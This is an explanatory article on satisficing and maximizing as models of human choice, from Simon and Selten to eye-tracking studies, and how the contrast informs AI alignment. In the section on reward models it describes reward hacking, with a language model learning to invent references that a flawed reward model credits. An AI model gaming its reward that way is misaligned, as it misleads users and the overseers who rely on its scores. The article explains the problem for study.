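# Satisficing and maximizing as models of human preferences for AI alignment

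## What is satisficing, and why does it matter for AI alignment?

Satisficing is choosing an option that meets a threshold of acceptability, without seeking the best. Maximizing is choosing the option with the highest value, or the highest expected value, of some quantity. The political scientist and economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing", which combines "satisfy" and "suffice", to the study of decisions. He contrasted it with maximizing to explain how administrators and business firms behave. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, now use the same contrast to describe the people whose judgements train an AI system and to design systems that do not push a goal to an extreme.

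Economists usually describe preferences with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for what a person prefers. Since most actions can turn out in several ways, the theory weights each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results:

expected utility of action *a* = Σ P(*s* given *a*) × U(*s*), summed over the possible outcomes *s*.

A risky job with an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth nothing has an expected utility of 8, so a maximizer prefers it to a safe job worth 7. A satisficer has an aspiration level, the threshold at which it counts an outcome as good enough. If that level is 6, the satisficer can take the safe job without calculating the risky job's expected utility.

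### Why Simon doubted that people maximize

*Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon's (1978) Nobel lecture, traces the idea to a field study of Milwaukee's playgrounds in 1934–35. Two agencies ran the playgrounds jointly. Their heads seemed to agree on the purpose of the programme, yet they quarrelled constantly over how to split money between physical upkeep and play supervision. According to textbook economics, they should have moved money from one to the other until the last dollar did equal good in both. They could not do this because nobody had a measure of what a dollar achieved in either use. One head saw a playground as a patch of green in a crowded city, and the other saw it as a place where children played with adult guidance.

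Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior* described the limits on rational choice, but its first edition does not contain the word "satisficing", and some commentators read its decision-maker as a maximizer. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) put the idea in mathematical form without naming it. Simon introduced the name in a 1956 paper. According to *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), that paper showed how an organism with very limited cognitive abilities could survive by using this kind of strategy.

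Simon argued that maximizing requires too much of the chooser, who must know every available alternative and know, or be able to compute, the consequences of each. The chooser must also be certain how they will value those consequences, now and later, and be able to compare them all on one consistent scale. For example, Simon estimated that eight further moves by each player from a mid-game chess position allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. A player can examine far fewer by looking for a move that leads to a clearly won position and then checking the opponent's replies. When Simon tried this on two positions, he needed to examine fewer than a hundred lines in each.

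Simon offered all this as a hypothesis. The 1955 paper reports "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform the classical computations in complex situations, which is weaker than evidence that they do not. It rests on what Simon called casual empiricism, and he did not suggest that people always use these shortcuts. Economists also already had a defence, best known from Milton Friedman, that a theory of choice need not describe how people think if it predicts well enough. In his Nobel lecture, Simon answered that the successful predictions were mostly about aggregates, and that many different decision rules would produce them. For instance, demand curves slope downwards whether or not shoppers maximize. Friedman's defence is even weaker when the aim is to learn what particular people want from their choices, as AI developers are trying to do.

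### Three claims that share one word

The 1955 paper contains three ideas that are easy to run together. Take a tenant who wants a commute of at most forty minutes.

Satisficing may be a way of *searching*. The tenant views flats one after another and signs for the first that meets the threshold. The threshold determines only when the tenant stops looking, so the tenant may still prefer a shorter commute.

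Satisficing may also be a *rule of choice*, with no search involved. The tenant has the complete list of flats, divides it into acceptable and unacceptable, and takes any acceptable one. In Simon's formal version, the chooser defines a set of satisfactory outcomes and then looks for an action whose every possible outcome is in that set, which requires no probabilities. When several things matter, each has its own threshold. A job is acceptable if its salary, climate and prestige all meet their thresholds, so the chooser doesn't have to decide how much salary a milder winter is worth. There may be several acceptable options or none. If there are none, the chooser may widen the search or lower the aspiration level.

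Satisficing may instead describe the *structure of what a person values*. To this tenant, a fifteen-minute commute and a thirty-eight-minute one are equally good. Utility is a step function that equals 0 for outcomes that miss the threshold and 1 for outcomes that meet it, so exceeding the threshold adds nothing.

We can tell these cases apart by offering the tenant a free swap. Suppose the tenant has settled on the flat thirty-eight minutes away, and someone offers the one fifteen minutes away at the same rent and with no trouble. A tenant who was only saving search effort would gladly take the swap, while a tenant with step-shaped values would be indifferent. People can adopt a threshold rule for either reason, so we can't predict the tenant's response just from knowing that they followed one.

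Simon faced a version of this problem in his example of someone selling a house who regards 15,000 dollars as acceptable but would surely rather have 25,000 than 16,000. One of his answers was that offers arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Another was that if extra money matters less and less, a step function may be a fair approximation to a value curve that climbs steeply and then flattens. Neither answer implies that the seller is strictly indifferent to the higher price.

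The seller can even be a maximizer. In an appendix, Simon worked out the best acceptance price for someone who knows the probabilities of future offers. Each day, it equals the price the seller can expect by refusing today and acting optimally from tomorrow. If tomorrow is the last day and will bring an offer of either 14,000 or 18,000 dollars with equal chances, the seller should accept anything above 16,000 today. An onlooker would see the seller take the first offer above a threshold, even though the seller was maximizing the expected price. Simon doubted that real sellers have enough information to do this. He thought they start with a high acceptance price and adjust it as they see offers.

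Step-shaped values are compatible with maximizing too. If U is 1 for outcomes that reach the aspiration level *A* and 0 for the rest, the expected-utility formula reduces to

expected utility of action *a* = P(outcome ≥ *A*, given *a*).

If a person with such values maximizes expected utility, they maximize their chance of clearing the threshold. Artinger and colleagues give the example of a 1968 model by Karl Borch, in which a decision maker tries to make bankruptcy as unlikely as possible. Such a person is content with any solvent outcome but prefers a 99% chance of solvency to a 98% chance. So although the threshold limits how much of the good thing they want, it doesn't limit how hard they will work to be sure of getting it.

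Real thresholds are probably less sharp than a step function. Li, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Quantifying Bounded Rationality*, allow for this with utility functions that stay within a tolerance ε of a step, and they checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. They prove that if ε is below one half, the function has only one threshold, because between two different thresholds its value would have to be within ε of both 0 and 1, which is impossible. They also prove that their way of ranking gambles agrees with expected-utility maximization for these near-steps. That agreement depends largely on their definition of expected value, which treats all functions close to the same step alike and so ignores any remaining preference among outcomes on the same side of the threshold. The result concerns how an agent values outcomes and doesn't address how it searches for them.

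Writers use "satisficing" in different senses. Artinger and colleagues found that the broadest sense covers any decision model that doesn't optimize, a usage they could not find in Simon's early work. A common narrower reading treats satisficing as a way to save effort compared with maximizing. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) rejects that reading because a satisficer aims at a range of acceptable outcomes, while an optimizer aims at a point, and the satisficer behaves differently once inside the range. The choice of reading matters for AI. If people use thresholds only to save effort, a system that finds them something better without extra effort on their part has helped them, but if they care only about reaching the threshold, the same system has wasted its effort and may have damaged something else in the process.

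### How human preferences train a language model

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a large body of text, from which it learns to continue a passage plausibly. That alone does not make it a good assistant, so they then train it on human preferences. The common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. As *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) outlines it, developers first train a reward model on people's preferences, then optimize the language model against it.

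Developers usually start by having people read two responses to the same request and mark the better one. They use many of these judgements to train the reward model, a separate model that scores responses, so that it tends to score the preferred response higher. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response over another depends on the difference between the two scores. An algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Developers can also leave the language model unchanged, generate several responses to each request and keep the one with the highest score.

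So the method involves maximizing in two places. It treats each comparison as a sign, perhaps a noisy one, that the rater saw more value in the chosen response. It then trains the language model towards higher scores, with no score treated as high enough.

The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want but may not always match it. Suppose raters tend to prefer answers that cite references, because careful answers usually do. The reward model learns to give higher scores to answers with references. A language model trained against it may then learn to invent references, which earn the same credit as real ones and are much easier to produce. Scoring high on the proxy without giving people what they want is called reward hacking.

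The harder a system optimizes for a flawed reward model's scores, the more likely it is to exploit the flaws. Suppose a reward model is roughly right about nearly all responses, but one response in 100,000 exploits a flaw and scores far above any honest answer. Someone who draws ten responses and keeps the highest scorer will almost never get a flawed one, and will usually get a good answer. With the same reward model, someone who draws a million will have about ten flawed responses and will keep one of them. Training can have the same effect as the larger draw, because it moves the language model towards whatever scores well, including kinds of response that no rater ever saw. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people or machines start aiming at it. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024)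 reports that the AI safety field views such side effects of maximization as a major source of risk once very capable systems act on their own.

### Modelling satisficers and building them

Two proposals would replace maximizing with satisficing. The first is to treat people as satisficers when interpreting their judgements. A rater who picks a response may have found it better than the alternative, or may have found it good enough and stopped reading. A reward model that assumes raters always compare both responses will learn the wrong thing from those who stopped early. The second proposal is to build AI systems that satisfice, so that they stop optimizing a proxy before its flaws dominate the results.

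One can accept the modelling proposal and still build a maximizer, as *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* roughly does. Starting from the claim that people satisfice, it presents SITAlign, a method for steering a language model's output as it writes. SITAlign maximizes one main reward, such as helpfulness, while requiring others, such as harmlessness, to reach set thresholds. The thresholds put less optimization pressure on the harmlessness score, but any flaw in the helpfulness score is as exposed as before, apart from a penalty for departing from the original model. The method also follows Simon less closely than it appears to. The paper credits him with optimizing primary objectives while keeping the rest acceptable, but his 1955 rule for several goals sets a threshold for every one of them and maximizes none.

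The proposal to build AI systems that satisfice doesn't depend on any view about human psychology. Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues (2024), in *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build learning agents that aim for satisfactory behaviour because finding the optimum takes more data. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* describes a planner that is given an aspiration set, a region of acceptable values for several measures at once. The planner chooses actions so that the expected totals fall inside this region, and never combines the measures into a single score to maximize. A quantilizer picks at random from the better actions within a range that people already trust. All three designs would make as much sense if every human were a perfect maximizer, because an AI's proxy for their wishes would still be imperfect.

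Simon's argument supports modelling people as satisficers more than it supports building machines that satisfice. Human knowledge and calculation are limited, which is a good reason to expect thresholds in people's choices. These limits are looser for machines and continue to loosen, so the case for building satisficers has to rest mainly on the cost of data or the danger of optimizing a flawed target too well. One proposal can therefore fail without the other. Experiments showing that raters look for the best response would count against modelling them as satisficers, but optimizing a flawed proxy would still be dangerous. Similarly, a proof that satisficing machines are unsafe would not be evidence about how people make choices.

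## How do people set and revise their aspiration levels?

If people choose by thresholds, a model of their choices has to explain how those thresholds are set and what changes them. A fixed threshold predicts little. If it is low, nearly every option passes, and the model cannot predict which one a person will take. If it is too high, nothing passes, and the model predicts that the person never chooses. Most theories of aspiration levels therefore let the threshold change with experience.

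### Searching one option at a time

In Simon's 1955 model, a person who examines options one at a time takes the first satisfactory one. A chess player who sees a forced mate generally plays it without looking for another. If several moves lead to mate, the player's choice depends on which they consider first, and Simon had no theory to predict that order. A house sale is easier to model because the offers arrive in a definite order.

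Simon then allowed the aspiration level to change. It rises when a person finds satisfactory options easily and falls when they struggle to find them. He called this a "vague principle" and gave no formula for it. A job hunter, for example, might want at least $50,000 a year. If eight of the first ten openings pay that much, the level rises, perhaps to $60,000, until only one or two openings meet it. If none of the first thirty pays that much, the level falls until an opening meets it. Adjusting the level therefore tends to leave a person with at least one acceptable option, but not many.

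The job hunter could also keep the level and start looking in another city. Simon calls a chooser more persistent the more they respond to failure by widening the search rather than lowering the level. He gave students and friends a problem in which one action would lead to either a very large profit or ruin, depending on an event whose probability they could not compute. They were reluctant to choose from the actions the problem allowed, and widened the search by trying to invent others that depended less on the event. Simon also thought that people probably raise their levels differently from how they lower them.

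When an action is risky, people must also decide what their aspiration level applies to. In a 1953 draft of the paper, Simon considered thresholds for an action's worst payoff, its expected payoff, and its chance of falling short of some payoff. An investor could require that a fund never lose more than a tenth of its value, return 5% on average, or have less than a 5% chance of a loss. The investor can apply the first requirement without knowing any probabilities, but not the other two.

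### Targets that follow results

Simon took the term "aspiration level" from psychology. In 1944 Kurt Lewin, Tamara Dembo, Leon Festinger and Pauline Sears reviewed the research in a chapter called *Level of Aspiration*. In a typical experiment, a person repeats a task that yields a score, such as throwing rings at a peg, and says before each round what score they will aim for. People mostly raised their goal after reaching it and lowered it after missing it. Other people's scores also influenced the goals they set.

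According to the four psychologists, a harder goal is more satisfying to reach, but people are less likely to reach it. People therefore choose the difficulty at which the attraction of success most outweighs the unpleasantness of failure, with each weighted by its probability. This is close to maximizing expected utility, with goals as the options. So the research from which Simon borrowed the aspiration level already included a theory in which people maximize when they set it.

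Richard Cyert and James March applied the idea to companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Sinha, Bromiley and Joseph, in *Aspiration Adaptation*, give their formula for a firm's target, which in words is

new target = *a*₁ × old target + *a*₂ × own last result + *a*₃ × comparable firms' last result,

where the three weights add up to one. Suppose a firm aimed to sell 100 units and sold 80, while comparable firms sold 90, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The new target is 50 + 24 + 18 = 92. If sales stay the same everywhere, the next target is 88, and later ones approach 84. The firm never becomes satisfied with its 80 units, because its rivals' results hold the target above its own. This matters because managers who miss a target look for improvements in the area where they missed it, while managers who meet it tend to leave things as they are.

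If no weight is negative, the new target must lie between the lowest and highest of the three numbers the formula combines, so the formula cannot describe a firm that aims higher than anything it or its rivals have planned or achieved. When Sinha and colleagues fitted the formula to the targets of MBA teams running a simulated battery maker, the weights added up to only 0.78, and the weight on the old target was negative. The simulation may explain part of this, since it bankrupted teams that fell far short of their own targets, which gave teams a reason to avoid ambitious ones. A model that separated the effects of the firm's own record and its industry's growth, and let those effects differ above and below the target, fitted the data better.

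A level that follows results can follow them downwards. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) uses a level for the *change* in performance that a manager demands from a new option:

new level = α × latest change in performance + (1 − α) × old level.

Here α is the speed of adjustment. If α is 0.5, the old level is 0, and performance has just dropped by 4, then the new level is −2. The manager will therefore accept an option that makes things worse by up to 2. A hill-climbing search, which moves only to better options, would reject any such option. Not adjusting also has a drawback, because under the learning rule in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, a learner whose aspiration level is out of reach never settles on an action.

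### Selten's rules for several goals

These formulas all adjust a single aspiration level, but most choices involve several goals, and someone who falls short has to decide which of them to relax. In 1962, the economists Reinhard Selten and Heinz Sauermann published a theory of how people make this decision, and Selten restated it in 1998 as aspiration adaptation theory.

Selten (2011), in *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*, argued that people cannot be the consistent maximizers of standard theory, because checking a large body of preferences for consistency is an NP-complete problem, and no fast general method is known for such problems. In his theory, the decision maker has several goals and never merges them into one score. His example is a firm that cares about profit and market share. Each goal has a scale with a limited number of steps, and an aspiration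 level consists of one step on each scale. A level is feasible if at least one available plan meets it on every goal. The decision maker doesn't know in advance which levels are feasible, but can find out by asking about one level at a time.

Two further things guide the process. An urgency order ranks the goals by which the decision maker would most like to raise next. A retreat variable is the goal they lower when the current level is not feasible. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, set out the 1998 rules formally. In words, they are:

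1. If the level is not feasible, lower the retreat variable by one step, and repeat until the level is feasible.
2. If the level is feasible and at least one goal can go up a step, raise the most urgent goal that can.
3. If the level is feasible and no goal can go up, stop and carry out a plan that meets it.

Suppose a bakery owner has three plans and thinks about profit in steps of $10,000 and market share in steps of five percentage points.

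| Plan | Yearly profit (dollars) | Market share |
|---|---|---|
| Raise prices | 60,000 | 10% |
| Hold prices | 40,000 | 15% |
| Cut prices | 30,000 | 20% |

The owner starts from last year's levels of 20,000 dollars in profit and a 10% market share, which all three plans meet. If profit is more urgent, the owner raises the profit aspiration in steps of 10,000 to 60,000, which only the first plan reaches. No plan gives 70,000, and none gives 60,000 with a 15% share, so the owner stops and raises prices. If market share is more urgent, the owner raises the share aspiration to 15% and then 20%, finds that 25% is impossible, raises the profit aspiration to 30,000 and ends up cutting prices.

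The urgency order can also change during the process. An owner who cares most about profit until it reaches $40,000, and then about market share, moves the aspiration levels to $40,000 and 10%, then to $40,000 and 15%, and stops there with the plan to hold prices. No fixed weighting of the two goals would select this plan. Holding prices beats raising them only if a percentage point of market share is worth more than $4,000, and beats cutting them only if a point is worth less than $2,000. Hegelich and colleagues note that weighted sums miss such compromises. A more complicated utility function could still select the plan, so the choice alone doesn't prove that the owner has no utility function.

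Now suppose the owner starts too high, aiming for a profit of 60,000 dollars and a market share of 20%. If profit is the retreat variable, the owner lowers the profit goal to 50,000, then 40,000 and finally 30,000 dollars, and cuts prices. If market share is the retreat variable, the owner lowers the share goal to 10% and raises prices. The retreat variable need not be the least urgent goal. An owner can care most about raising profit when things go well and still lower the profit goal first when they go badly.

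Selten's decision maker is more demanding than Simon's. All three plans met the bakery's starting level, so Simon's decision maker could have taken any of them. Selten's would keep raising the goals until none could go up a step without another going down. *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (Rosenfeld and Kraus, 2011) describes the theory differently, with the decision maker seeking a "good enough" value for one goal at a time and not trying to exceed it. The two accounts agree only if the top step of each scale is all that the decision maker wants. If it isn't, Selten's theory still differs from maximizing because the decision maker doesn't compare the possible end points. For example, an owner who stops at the plan to raise prices never considers whether cutting them would have been better overall.

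The theory handles risk by adding goals. A bank, for instance, can set a target for the highest default rate it could survive. Its managers then have to decide which default rates to prepare for, which Selten thought much easier than judging the probability of each. In his experiments, participants mostly revised one goal at a time, as the rules predict, but the software told them which levels were feasible. Someone looking for a flat doesn't have that information. Selten's 1998 paper allows for this with what he called cautious optimism, where people whose search is using up time or money lower a level only once they can see that it is infeasible.

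According to Hegelich and colleagues, Selten left open where the first aspiration level and the urgency order come from. They avoid the question in their own AI system by having its operator supply both.

### A maximizer with a threshold

A chooser can also calculate the threshold. Some economists therefore regard satisficing as ordinary maximizing with the cost of search included. Consider a house seller who gets offers spread evenly between 0 and 100 (in thousands of dollars, say) and pays *c* for each one, perhaps in advertising and upkeep. If the best offer so far is *r*, the next one beats it with probability (100 − *r*)/100, and when it does, it beats it by (100 − *r*)/2 on average. The expected gain from waiting for one more offer is the product of the two. The seller should wait as long as this exceeds *c*, so the best acceptance price satisfies

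(100 − *r*)² / 200 = *c*.

If *c* is 2, then *r* is 80. One offer in five is at least that high, so the seller needs five offers on average and pays 10 for them. The accepted offer averages 90, which leaves 80 after that cost. An acceptance price of 90 would leave only 75, because the seller would need ten offers on average, and a price of 70 would leave about 78.

Rosenfeld and Kraus work out the same rule for someone buying a television. Prices average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200, each visit to a shop costs 15, and the buyer can return to any earlier shop. The buyer should stop at the first price of about 789 or less, however many visits remain. Once another visit isn't worth 15, later visits won't be either, because the best price found so far can only improve, which leaves less to gain.

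Thresholds of this kind can also fall over time without any change in aspirations. Suppose the seller pays nothing for offers but must sell within three days, and receives one offer a day, which expires that evening. Under the rule in Simon's appendix, the seller should require at least 62.5 on the first day, at least 50 (the average offer) on the second, and accept any offer on the third. An onlooker would see the seller become less demanding after turning down offers, as Simon's principle predicts, even though the seller planned the lower thresholds in advance. A maximizer who is unsure of the market will also lower the threshold after a few poor offers, because they are evidence that demand is weak.

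These sellers still differ from Simon's in where their threshold comes from and what they must know to set it. A maximizing seller needs what Simon called "virtually complete information" about the probabilities of all relevant later offers, while Simon's seller starts with a high price and only adjusts it to the offers that arrive.

The maximizer's threshold depends on the cost and distribution of offers, so it can change before any new offer arrives. If the cost of an offer drops from 2 to 0.5, the threshold rises from 80 to 90, and it approaches 100 as the cost approaches zero. If offers are instead spread between 40 and 60, with the same average as before, a maximizer who pays 2 for each offer accepts anything above about 51. Simon's seller would respond to either change only after experiencing its effects. After a run of low offers, Simon's seller lowers the price, while a maximizer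 who knows the market and has no deadline keeps the same threshold.

How much a seller loses by lacking this knowledge depends on the starting aspiration level. Suppose a seller pays 2 for each offer, first demands 95, and lowers the demand by 5 after each offer that falls short. If offers range from 0 to 100, this seller nets about 76 on average, only 4 less than a maximizer. If offers range from 0 to 50, the seller pays for ten offers before the demand comes within range, and nets about 14 on average, compared with about 36 for a maximizer. The rule of thumb works well if the first aspiration level roughly suits the market, but neither Simon nor Selten explained how people arrive at that level.

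A defender of maximizing could reply that learning about the market is one more activity to optimize. Simon accepted part of this. He wrote that we could speak of an optimal degree of persistence if people could measure payoffs and search costs in the same units, but that in general they do not know the costs and have no weights for comparing several goals. Selten went further in 2001, in an argument that Hegelich and colleagues reconstruct. Someone facing an unfamiliar problem with limited time must first decide how to divide that time, which is itself an unfamiliar problem that takes time, and so on without end. If every step takes at least some minimum time, nobody can optimize the whole procedure. A seller can still calculate *r* from rough estimates of the cost and the likely offers, but must at some point accept those estimates without having shown that more research wouldn't be worthwhile.

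## Do people actually satisfice?

It is hard to tell whether people satisfice from their final choices alone, because those choices are consistent with almost any theory of how people search. The most useful experiments therefore also record what people look at, or how they change their minds before settling on a choice.

### Why final choices are not enough

A diner always reads the menu from top to bottom and orders the first acceptable dish. Soup, curry and pasta are all acceptable and always appear in that order. The diner therefore orders soup whenever the menu has it, curry when there is no soup, and pasta only when both are missing. A maximizer who likes soup best, curry second and pasta third would order the same meals.

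If a satisficer always searches in the same order, a maximizer with the right ranking will make all the same choices. That ranking puts the acceptable options first, in the order the satisficer reaches them, and the unacceptable ones below, in order of liking. Students in a behavioural economics course at Columbia University prove this as homework. If a satisficing diner chose soup over pasta, an economist who took them for a maximizer would conclude that they prefer soup, when they may like pasta more and have reached the soup first.

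If the search order varies and nobody records it, satisficing fits every possible set of choices. If a diner chooses soup over pasta on Monday and pasta over soup on Tuesday, an economist can explain both choices by assuming that both dishes are acceptable and that the diner noticed a different one first each day.

Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus (2022), in *A simple satisficing model*, show how much can depend on the order. In their model, a person considers options one by one and accepts an option of utility *v* with probability

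1 / (1 + e^(*t* − *v*)), where *t* is the threshold.

Suppose the threshold *t* is −3 and there are five options with utilities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. A person who considers the best option first chooses it 99% of the time, but a person who works up from the worst chooses the best only about three times in 100,000, because they nearly always accept something earlier. Sandorf and Campbell looked for satisficing in an ordinary survey, where they had to assume that people considered the options from left to right. They tried 944 possible threshold rules and found that only a minority of respondents used one, but they could easily have misclassified satisficers who read the options in another order.

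Researchers can get round the problem by recording how a person's provisional choice changes as they think. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, worked out how to infer preferences from such records. If the diner first chooses soup and then switches to pasta, they have considered both and prefer pasta. If they are a satisficer, the switch also shows that soup wasn't good enough to end their search. So if they later order soup from a menu of soup and curry, they must have considered the curry too and liked it less. If they then order curry from a menu of curry and pasta, they contradict the theory. Curry is worse than soup, so it shouldn't have ended their search either, and they should have gone on to consider the pasta and chosen it.

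The other solution is to record which options people look at, and in what order. *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (Dean, 2017) derives two predictions from satisficing. People should choose the last option they looked at, unless they looked at all of them, and the value of the best option they have seen should predict whether they keep searching.

### Tracking provisional choices

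Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, asked New York University students to choose among amounts of money written out as sums, such as "nine plus four minus six". Each sum had three or seven additions and subtractions, and each screen had 10, 20 or 40 sums. The researchers knew which option was best, but the students had to do the arithmetic to find it. In the first experiment, which had no time limit, 22 students missed the best option 38% of the time. On the hardest screens, with 40 long sums, they missed it 65% of the time and lost $7.12 on average.

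Students who satisfice would make these mistakes, but so would students who check every sum and are bad at arithmetic. A second experiment, with 76 students and 1,066 screens, could distinguish between these explanations. Students had up to two minutes and could change their selection at any time. Their pay depended on what they had selected at a random moment, and they learned which moment only afterwards, so it made sense to always have selected the best amount they had found so far.

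When the sums were short, about 95% of selections fitted a pattern of moving only to larger amounts. When they were long, about 84% did. Students also tended to carry on when they held a small amount and stop when they held a large one. Caplin and colleagues estimated the amount at which they stopped for each type of screen:

| Options on screen | Threshold with short sums | Threshold with long sums |
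|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

A rule of stopping above these amounts and continuing below them matched 78% to 90% of the students' decisions, depending on the screen. Stopping at random would match half. The researchers fitted the thresholds to the same decisions, so these percentages measure how well the rule describes these students, not how well it would predict new ones. The rule did better than the alternatives they tried. Students who found a large amount straight away stopped early, so they did not seem to search for a fixed time. Bad arithmetic did not explain the results either. In simulations, error-prone students who checked all 40 long sums missed the best one 44% of the time, while the real students in this experiment missed it 81% of the time. The simulated students also switched to smaller amounts more often than the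 real ones.

The students seem to have set their thresholds more by rule of thumb than by calculation. They had seen how the amounts were distributed, so a maximizer's best threshold, like the television buyer's, would not depend on the number of options, yet the students' thresholds rose with it. A maximizer in the second experiment should also have lowered its threshold as time passed, because later selections were less likely to count, but Caplin and colleagues found no sign that students did this. Students did, however, lower their thresholds for long sums, as a maximizer would when each option takes more effort to check.

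About half of the students searched mostly from the top of the screen to the bottom, and they did worse when the best option was further down.

### Tracking eye movements

*Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues, 2011) studied how 41 hungry Caltech students chose between snacks. People can recognise a familiar chocolate bar in a fraction of a second, whereas checking a sum takes several steps of arithmetic. The students first rated 70 snacks from −5 to 5, then made 75 choices from sets of 4, 9 or 16 snacks. They had three seconds per choice, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each student could eat the snack they had picked in one randomly chosen round, and lost $3 if they had failed to choose in time.

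The researchers compared three accounts of when people stop looking at new snacks:

- A maximizer for whom looking costs nothing sees as many snacks as time allows, then picks the best.
- A satisficer stops at the first snack that reaches a threshold, or when time runs out.
- A hybrid searcher may stop after any look, and becomes more likely to do so as time passes and as the best snack seen so far gets better.

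The students did not behave like the first kind of searcher, because they often stopped with time left and snacks unseen. They did not behave like satisficers either. A satisficer's chance of stopping should jump from about 0 to 100% once a snack reaches the threshold. The students' chance rose gradually with the rating of the snack in view and never passed 50%, even in the first two seconds, when they still had time to continue. Averaging over students with different thresholds would smooth out the jump, but it would not easily explain why students stopped at the top-rated snacks less than half the time.

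The hybrid account fitted best. It roughly reproduced how many snacks students looked at and how good their choices were, although with four snacks it predicted choices about 0.3 seconds too fast. This is a fairly lenient test, because Reutskaja and colleagues had adjusted the model to match the students' average speed and choice quality. A searcher who becomes more willing to stop as good options turn up could also be a maximizer who takes the effort of looking into account. In *Information Search and Choice in Preference Measurement*, Yang, Toubia and De Jong (2015) fitted a model of this kind to eye movements and choices. In their model, consumers weigh the effort of getting information against the benefit of a better decision.

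The layout of the screen had a large effect on what the students chose. In sets of nine, they chose the middle snack about 60% more often than average, although the researchers had placed the snacks at random. The researchers scored an average snack on the screen as 0% and the best as 100%. Students' choices scored 91% when their favourites happened to be where they usually looked, and 30% when their least-liked snacks were there. Someone who saw only the final choices could easily have mistaken these effects for differences in taste.

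Another eye-tracking study, *A Satisficing Choice Model* (Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe, 2012), gave more support to satisficing. It recorded how people looked at products and fitted a model in which a product must be acceptable on every feature, so a low price cannot make up for a poor score elsewhere. The results strongly supported a satisficing stopping rule. The model also predicted held-out choices better than a multinomial logit model, a standard model in which strengths can offset weaknesses. That comparison tests two ideas together, though, because the models differ in both when people stop searching and how they judge each product. Sandorf and colleagues report that these shoppers kept searching after finding a satisfactory product, perhaps to confirm that they had chosen well. If so, the threshold marks when people have found a good candidate, but they may still look at others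 before committing to it.

Thomas and colleagues, in *Uncovering the computational mechanisms underlying many-alternative choice*, removed the time limit. Their 49 participants each made 200 choices from sets of 9, 16, 25 or 36 snacks. They did not look at every snack, which again counts against exhaustive search. But they chose the last snack they had looked at in only 44.6% of trials, and the figure was almost the same when they had left some snacks unseen. In those trials, a strict satisficer would always have chosen the last snack they looked at. Participants often returned to snacks they had already seen, and did so more as the trial went on.

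The researchers then compared a soft version of satisficing, much like the hybrid above, with two models in which people build up evidence for each snack until one has enough. The soft version best fit the choices and response times of 39% to 65% of participants, depending on the number of snacks, a larger share than any other model. However, one of the evidence models better explained why people tended to choose the snacks they looked at longest. In that model, people compare the snacks with each other, and looking at one makes it more attractive. Since participants decided for themselves where to look, some of the effect may have arisen because they looked longer at snacks they had begun to favour.

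People do stop searching early, and they stop sooner when they have found something good. But a sharp threshold describes their behavior better when they are checking sums than when they are glancing at snacks. This may be because looking at another snack takes almost no effort, so they have little reason to settle for the first acceptable one.

### Maximizing as a personality trait

Psychologists have mostly studied whether some people are more inclined to maximize than others, rather than whether people satisfice. For *Maximizing Versus Satisficing* (2002), Schwartz, Ward and colleagues gave questionnaires to 1,747 people, including students, health workers, people at a railway station and people waiting for jury duty. Their Maximization Scale has 13 statements, which people rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Some are about high standards, and others are about habits,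 such as checking other radio stations while listening to a good one, or everyday difficulties, such as finding clothes or choosing a present for a friend.

People who scored higher on maximizing reported more regret and depression, and less happiness, optimism and satisfaction with life. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that this is partly because maximizers want the best option, so every option they haven't examined gives them a reason to doubt their choice. Satisficers can ignore the remaining options once they find one that is good enough.

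Maximizers may still get better results but enjoy them less. Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006) tested this in *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* with 548 job-seeking students at 11 American colleges and universities. The students answered 11 of the scale's questions in the autumn of their final year and reported on their search until the following May. Those in the upper half of the scale found jobs that paid $44,515 on average, compared with $37,085 for those in the lower half. But they were less satisfied with those jobs (7.0 against 7.6 on a nine-point scale) and felt worse throughout the search. The difference in satisfaction remained when the researchers took salary into account.

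The salary result comes from fewer than a third of the original students, because many had dropped out or had not yet accepted a job. High scorers did not get significantly more interviews or offers. Part of their salary advantage was associated with relying more on outside sources such as company rankings, career services, family and comparisons with other students. The researchers controlled for grades, field of study and university rank, but students who cared more about pay might both score higher on the scale and choose better-paid jobs.

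The study also doesn't show how many of the students were satisficers. Iyengar and colleagues split the students at the median score, which labels half of them "satisficers" however they actually make choices. The scale can rank people, but it has no cutoff below which a person counts as a satisficer.

Researchers also dispute what the scale measures. Answers to its questions are only moderately consistent with one another. On a common index of consistency, where 1 is the maximum, the full scale scored 0.71 and the shorter version in the job study scored 0.6. When Schwartz and colleagues analysed the answers, the 13 questions fell into three groups, and two of the questions also grouped with their separate measure of regret, so some of the link between maximizing and regret may come from the wording of the questions. A satisficer could also get a high score. Someone with a high aspiration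 level for clothes will say that they have high standards and struggle to find anything they like, even if they buy the first thing that meets that level.

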